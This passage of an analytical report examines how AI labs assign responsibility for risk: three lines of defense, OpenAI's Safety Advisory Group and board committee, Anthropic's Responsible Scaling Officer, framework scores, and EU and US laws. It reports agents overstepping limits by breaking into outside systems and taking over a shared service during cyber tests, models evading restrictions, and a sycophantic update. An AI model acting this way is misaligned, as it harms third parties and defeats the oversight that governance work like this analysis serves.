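A skeptic could reasonably argue that these failures have little to do with how labs arrange their teams. On this view, OpenAI made a rushed decision when it resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service, and a commercial one when it released the sycophantic update because users liked it. Google made a mistake when it applied a penalty in the wrong place. The skeptic would expect all three from a lab with perfectly drawn team boundaries.

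Similar accidents happened in organizations with different structures, which is the best evidence for the skeptic. OpenAI had a central Preparedness team when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, which mixes domain specialists with shared engineers, disclosed that same month that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during cyber tests. The UK AI Security Institute has both domain groups and general ones. According to OpenAI, the institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving outside services during a cyber test there. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all seem to have underestimated what agents would do to finish a task.

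The companies' own explanations also call for caution. "Our teams need to coordinate better" is a comfortable conclusion for a company after an accident, because nobody in particular has to take the blame, the suggested fix doesn't slow anything down, and the claim is hard for outsiders to check. A company is less likely to announce that a manager knew about the danger and went ahead because of a deadline. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is more credible than most in this respect, since the company admits that decision-makers heard the testers' doubts and overruled them.

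But structure and pressure can both be part of the explanation. Vaughan found that schedule pressure at NASA affected what people came to treat as normal, while the structure affected who heard about it. The same could be true of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A team under less pressure might have stopped the evaluation on June 27, and even a hurried team might have stopped it if someone had told them that models had been evading restrictions since May.

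The likely remedy for each failure depends on what the people who made the decision knew at the time. If someone else in the company had a relevant fact that never reached them, better connections between teams could have changed the outcome. That is true of OpenAI's observation in May, and probably of its unused research on emotional reliance. If they knew the main facts and went ahead, as on June 27 and with the sycophantic update, the remedy has more to do with who can stop a run or a launch. In Google's case, it isn't clear that anyone knew about the mistake while it was happening, so an automatic check would probably have helped more than either remedy.

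On this evidence, gaps between teams contributed to two of the three incidents but were probably not the main cause of either. The sample is tiny and only includes failures that the companies chose to disclose or couldn't hide, so it would leave out a danger that fell between two teams but hasn't yet caused visible harm. Regrouping staff by domain or technique would have addressed the public cases only indirectly. A rule that any sign of a model evading its restrictions must go to security and alignment staff the same day would have taken less effort, and it might have prevented the Hugging Face attack more than a month before it began.

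## Who answers for each risk, and who can overrule the team that does?

In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that a cyber evaluation didn't need to stop. The leaders who could have overruled them don't seem to have known enough to do so. Grouping staff by domain or by technique doesn't settle who should make such a decision or who can reverse it. AI labs could copy the standard way that many companies in finance and aviation divide responsibility for risk.

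### Three lines of defense

The standard model is called *three lines of defense*. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted it for AI companies, mainly using the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020. It divides the work among three groups:

1. Operating teams develop and provide the product, and manage the risks that come with it.
2. Oversight teams, such as risk management and compliance, give the operating teams expert help but also monitor and challenge them.
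3. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

Operating and oversight teams are both part of management, so the chief executive can overrule either. Internal auditors work independently of management. Outside board members work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't answer to those executives.

The table applies the model to the teams at an AI lab. The placements are judgments, because a team's place depends more on its duties than on its name.

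| Team or body | Likely place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers who train models, product managers** | Operating | Their work creates the risk |
| **Classifier group** | Operating | It builds and runs a protection |
| **Central red team** | Oversight | It tests protections that others built |
| **Domain team that does the whole job** | Operating and oversight | It builds safeguards and also judges them |
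| **Internal review committee** | Oversight | It questions the evidence before a decision |
| **Board safety committee** | Above management | It oversees the executives |

The domain team fits the model worst, because it checks its own work unless someone outside the team has to approve the result.

Schuett would give ultimate responsibility for a risk to the executive in charge of research or product development, and make research leads responsible for their own projects. On this view, the people developing a model own its biological risk, and a biology lead in the safety department helps and challenges them. This makes it harder for researchers to treat safety as another department's problem, but it makes people with strong reasons to continue development responsible for the risk.

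Schuett's main argument for the model is that it can expose gaps. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a danger, or nobody may be responsible for a diffuse one. Auditors who examine the whole system are more likely to notice this than a team that looks only at its own domain. For example, they might ask who is responsible for AI models that recognize when they are being tested.

Schuett summarizes several objections from critics. Companies often reward operating teams for profits more than for caution. Oversight teams can work so closely with operating teams that they adopt their attitudes, and may see only what the operating teams choose to show them. Oversight teams and auditors may lack the skill to challenge specialists. The extra layers take time and money, and they can create a false sense of security if everyone assumes someone else will catch the problem.

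The lack of skill is probably the most serious of these problems for AI labs. Few people know enough about both biology and AI to challenge a biology team, and the team has probably hired some of them already. An oversight body that covers every domain may therefore need outside specialists to advise it on each one.

There is little evidence that the model works, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did, but the sample was small and the survey didn't measure risk directly.

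### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's February 2025 update describes the Safety Advisory Group as "cross-functional". The group covers every domain in the Preparedness Framework. It decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is in doubt, can ask for an independent expert's opinion, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Because the same group sees both the biology and the cyber evidence, it could notice if one team's tests were much weaker than the other's.

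The group has limited power to act on what it notices. The company's leadership can decide without it, so the group can't "filibuster", as OpenAI put it in the framework. Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who keeps objecting to launches can therefore be reappointed only by the executives who want those launches.

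In April 2025, Obsolete reported that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. A spokesperson said Agarwal was effectively running all of the governance work, including deciding which protections were necessary. By then, OpenAI had spread its preparedness work across several teams, so the group was one of the few places where the results came together. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were siloed even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised".

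OpenAI planned to rotate the group's leadership every year. Rotation brings in new perspectives, and the company can reappoint members to keep some experience. But a new chair has to learn how evaluations in very different domains compare, and might leave the role soon afterward. Neither the 2025 framework nor the governance framework of May 2026 names the chair or the members, so an outsider can't tell from these documents whether the rotation has happened.

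The group's formal role seems to have changed little since 2025. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the governance framework, the company writes down why it considers a risk acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change the group's role. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

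In December 2025, OpenAI also announced plans to get outside advice on cybersecurity from a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to Bloomberg. The council could give the Safety Advisory Group some of the expertise it needs to question a cyber team, but it would be less useful for comparing cyber risks with biological ones.

### Can OpenAI's board stop a release?

The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent than the advisory group. Chief executive Sam Altman was an original member but had left by September 2024, when OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as chair. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an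 acceptable level. At least one member is therefore likely to question reassuring evidence about that risk.

Accounts of the committee's power differ. According to a TechCrunch report on OpenAI's appointment of Christiano, republished in Ukrainian by InternetUA, the committee has the final say on releases. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review a decision, but only the full board can reverse it. The terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 give the committee more power than the framework does. Under those terms, the committee can require further protections, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

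Most likely, executives decide whether to release a model and the committee can stop them. That is a real check, but it works only if the committee hears about a problem in time. In the Hugging Face case, important facts didn't reach the leaders of the incident response, so a committee further from the work could easily have missed them too. The power to halt releases also wouldn't by itself stop a dangerous evaluation of an unreleased model.

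Staff can take such information to the board if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute the reasons and argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, and wrote that all three were responsible for overseeing safety. It is better to have several bodies that can receive a warning than one, as long as no body leaves it for the others to handle.

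The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These evaluators could do some of what internal auditors do in the three lines model. Schuett points out that outside auditors often lack context and see a company only at one moment. Ongoing access would reduce both problems, and it would work best if the evaluators could report to the board without an executive's approval.

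### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic relies more on its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves important decisions together with the chief executive. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions about risk or to challenge them. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework that they assessed, the officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, so the officer couldn't also be an independent check on those decisions.

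The officer may not be independent of research either. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He presumably understands the evidence far better than a compliance lawyer would and has enough authority to get resources for the work. But if Kaplan still holds both posts, one of the two people who judge the risk also helps lead the research that creates it.

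Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect some of the company's directors. That power could help if executives made a series of bad decisions, but electing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

Google's current framework leaves approval to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", but version 2, from February 2025, gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. All three may still do this work, but readers of the current framework can't tell whether researchers, product managers or someone independent of both would settle a disagreement about a biology evaluation.

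xAI came closest to giving each domain its own risk owner, in its 2025 draft. Stelling and colleagues still gave its later framework only 25% for risk ownership, because it had few details. They gave it 10% for its rules on whether to proceed with a model and 0% for reporting risks to senior management. Naming an owner doesn't help much if nobody knows whom the owner reports to or what happens when the owner objects.

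| Company | Who brings the evidence | Who decides | Is the decider independent of research and product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Evaluation staff, through the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No, though the board committee is more independent |
| **Anthropic** | Unnamed internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No; in 2024 the officer was also chief science officer |
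| **Google** | Not named | Unnamed governance function | Unclear |
| **xAI** | Not named; possibly the domain's risk owner | Not clearly defined | Unclear |

Whether these arrangements work may depend on whether the domain team overestimates or underestimates the risk. Suppose a cyber team warns that a model is dangerous and the chief executive thinks the team is exaggerating. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the executive already has the power to go ahead, so the main need is a board that hears about the disagreement and can intervene. The Columbia investigators wanted an independent technical authority for much the same reason.

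If the team reports that a dangerous model is safe, nobody has a warning to pass on, and a powerful board won't help unless someone outside the team knows enough to doubt the result. OpenAI's advisory group could order another test, and Anthropic's officer could send the report back, but each would first need a reason to doubt it. A shared evaluation group or an outside laboratory could provide one by repeating some of the team's tests. Labs with strong domain teams probably need these independent checks more, because fewer people outside those teams understand the work.

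### What 12 companies have put in writing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through both internal and external oversight, as an element that many policies share. Stelling and colleagues examined how specific such commitments are by assessing the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

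Each criterion received a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and more important criteria carried more weight. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). One researcher drafted the risk governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance each counted for a quarter of the total.

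The median score for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25%, xAI 16% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 75%, so better governance commitments are possible.

| What the assessors looked for | Highest score | Other companies |
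|---|---|---|
| **Clear risk owners** | Microsoft, 75% | Nine of the 12 scored 25% or less |
| **Rules for deciding whether to proceed** | Six companies, 75% | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% |
| **Management risk committee** | G42, 90% | The median was 0% |
| **Executive risk officer** | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| **Advisory committee** | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic scored 10% |
| **Central risk function** | NVIDIA, 50% | All others scored 25% or less |
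| **Internal audit** | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0%, including OpenAI |

The companies did best on decision-making and much worse on independent checks. OpenAI has a standing committee but no executive risk officer, and Anthropic has the reverse. Either company could add what it lacks without regrouping its safety teams.

No company had an established central function to coordinate all of its risk management. NVIDIA came closest because it described teams with the authority and expertise to intervene, but it didn't specify their roles. A central function would be especially useful to a lab with domain teams, even if it ran no evaluations itself, because someone has to compare the teams' thresholds and find dangers that none of them covers.

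These scores measure documents and may be a poor guide to practice. A lab could have excellent internal oversight and publish almost nothing about it, or make detailed promises and break them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card it had committed to. The assessors also checked only whether a process existed on paper, so a committee of people who know nothing about biology could earn the same score as a committee of experts.

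These scores also call for caution because Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that, as they disclose, helped write G42's framework. They chose criteria that reward risk officers, challenge functions and internal audit, so a low score shows that a company hasn't promised these things but doesn't show that it would be safer with them. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind overall, while the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch both rate Google DeepMind higher. Those two assessments also consider evidence beyond the frameworks, such as safety research and model cards.

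Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic and Google have since published new versions. The gap in internal audit will probably last longer than any company's exact score, because filling it would take more than rewriting a document.

### What the law requires

Of the main laws and codes, the EU's Code of Practice covers structure in the most detail. It calls for companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the work is adequate. These resemble the three lines of defense with a board above them. A company can divide them among its board, executives, operational teams and auditors to suit its size and organization.

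The Code also describes one arrangement that counts as compliance. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risks. Executives in charge of research or product development own them and can pass parts of that responsibility to managers of particular research areas or products. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides the assurance.

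The Code ties ownership of a risk to the activities that create it, much as Schuett does, and favors neither domain teams nor technique groups. A lab could meet the Code's description by giving the monitoring executive either a biology team and a cyber team or an evaluation group and a red-teaming group.

Some labs' structures are harder to reconcile with the separation between research and monitoring. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president in July 2026. If that executive were the only one monitoring severe risks, OpenAI wouldn't fit the Code's example. But OpenAI could have given the formal job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, and the Code allows other arrangements. OpenAI's governance framework gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary,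 but that doesn't show who monitors the work from day to day.

California's SB 53 is less specific. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for making sure it follows its own procedures. It must also give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and pass those reports to its officers and directors every quarter. The law doesn't require an owner for each risk domain, a central red team or an executive risk officer.

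SB 53 may discourage companies from publishing details. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A lawyer might reasonably advise against naming a biology lead in the framework when that job could disappear in the next reorganization. The company could update its framework after each change, but it is easier to promise "internal governance structures and practices", as OpenAI does.

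New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a trade publication. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required each company to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The state later brought much of the law closer to California's. Even the original requirement was about compliance with the law as a whole, so one person could have been responsible for compliance in every risk domain.

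A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could make it harder for a company to leave responsibilities vague, because an auditor needs to know who was supposed to do what. But an auditor who only checks whether a lab followed its framework could confirm that the biology team filed its report on time without finding out whether its tests were any good.
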